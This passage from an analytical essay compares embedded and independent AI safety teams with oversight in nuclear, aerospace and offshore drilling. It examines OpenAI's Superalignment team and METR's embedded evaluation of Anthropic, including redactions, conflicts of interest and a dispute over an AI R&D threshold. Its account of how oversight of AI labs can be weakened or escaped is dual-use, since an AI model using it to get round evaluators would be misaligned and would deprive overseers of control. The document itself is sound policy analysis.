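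Ball also pointed out that OpenAI had no "Supercapabilities" team because making models more capable was everyone's job, and he thought safety should be too. Safety and capabilities work also overlap. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique, but it also made ChatGPT useful to the public. Ball acknowledged that the four accidents had complex causes and that "some centralized safety oversight is essential".

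The official findings on the shuttles mostly contradict Ball's reading. Managers overrode concerns from engineers, including those at Morton Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, while NASA's safety staff were absent or said little. In response, investigators recommended a more independent safety organization. Ball's point about distance has better support, because the Columbia board also criticized the gap between system safety and mainstream engineering.

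Fukushima is weak support for Ball's argument, since the parliamentary commission blamed regulators who were too close to the company. Deepwater Horizon supports it better, because the US Chemical Safety Board found that the companies involved had emphasized personal injuries over major hazards such as a blowout. But the presidential commission on the spill also recommended an independent safety agency, partly because the existing regulator collected revenue from the drilling it oversaw. Where managers do ignore a safety team, giving it more authority is as reasonable as dissolving it.

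Superalignment was also an awkward case for Ball's argument. The team's job was to work out how to align highly capable AI before it arrived, and OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team, according to an article in Lawfare. A reader objected in a comment on Ball's essay that the team was a research project, not an internal watchdog. Ball called this a fair point but still thought the team had expected the whole company to answer to it.

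Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, gave a different account when he resigned, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power). If he was right, the pledge did not protect the research, because the managers who made it still controlled the computers. Superalignment's history is therefore useful evidence about how to fund safety research but weak evidence about who should judge whether a model is safe.

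With his qualification about central oversight, Ball's position is compatible with independent assurance. His arguments are strongest for research and safeguards.

### Where the comparison weakens

AI labs lack the agreed safety thresholds of older industries, which weakens both embedded and independent reviewers. A nuclear inspector who finds a bad weld can cite the rule it breaks, while a reviewer at an AI lab must often argue about what the company's own wording means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had such a dispute with Anthropic over an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. A clearer threshold, preferably set by a public body,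 might have settled that question, but more independence would not have.

Labs also have no equivalent of the NRC, which must license a reactor before it can operate. Federal law protects the reporting line of a nuclear plant's quality staff, but a lab's executives can create an independent safety team one year and dissolve it the next. An in-house team is therefore a weaker protection at a lab than at a nuclear plant, however good its reporting line, and this strengthens the case for a regulator. Labs also cannot use delegated authority as Boeing does, because no agency has approval authority to delegate.

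Expertise is an argument for embedding safety teams in the labs, which have the unreleased models, the computing power and many of the people who understand how to train them. An outside reviewer with a strong legal position could still miss a danger, as the resident inspector at Davis-Besse did. But part of the labs' advantage is access, which they can choose to give to outside reviewers.

The overlap between safety and capability work also favours embedding safety teams, but only for research and safeguards. It makes independent assurance more important, because when a training method makes a model both safer and easier to sell, the people who developed it have a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to judge it favourably.

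Speed is the hardest problem for outsiders. Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years average one every three and a half months. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. On that schedule, a lab could release another model before outsiders finished judging the last one. A reactor may run for decades on one design, so a review that takes years remains useful for much longer. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledged that a society may need years or decades to agree on its thresholds.

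Fast releases therefore support embedding safety teams if the pace is fixed. Robinson would answer that the companies choose the pace and could slow it down. Some dangers also arise before a release, as the Hugging Face attack did, so a licence to sell a model would come too late to prevent them. This is a reason for reviewers to be present during training and testing, whoever employs them.

### Outside assessors with inside access

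Anthropic has tried to let outsiders see what an embedded employee sees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This puts them in a much better position than outsiders usually have on two of the five questions from the start: what reviewers can see and whether they can speak publicly.

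The right to publish is limited because Anthropic can remove confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers must still trust its judgement on evidence that it considered open to several interpretations.

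Who should appoint and pay evaluators is less settled. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. But Anthropic selects its own evaluators, and in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) it acknowledged that there was no established system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology beyond its fee.

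*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concluded that it is not. Gyges thought that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted lab staff. Gyges argued that such conflicts would probably force METR to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

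METR's later disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold counts somewhat against this criticism, because it shows that the evaluators would contradict their host in public. However, the disagreement did not require an immediate halt, since both sides thought the catastrophic risk was low. Friendly relations could also lead METR and Anthropic to share blind spots, and one disagreement does not rule that out.

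Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send its supervisors away, and the state backs their authority. METR can publish a warning, but it has no comparable power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

Besides METR, Anthropic was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Extra reviewers are most useful if their methods differ and their scopes overlap. If each one examines a separate part of the company's work, only one outside reviewer has a chance to catch any given fault.

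When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic noted that it had signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Companies can abandon a pledge more easily than a nuclear plant can ignore its legal requirements. Anthropic also wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The first evaluators may therefore have to negotiate those terms with the companies they assess.
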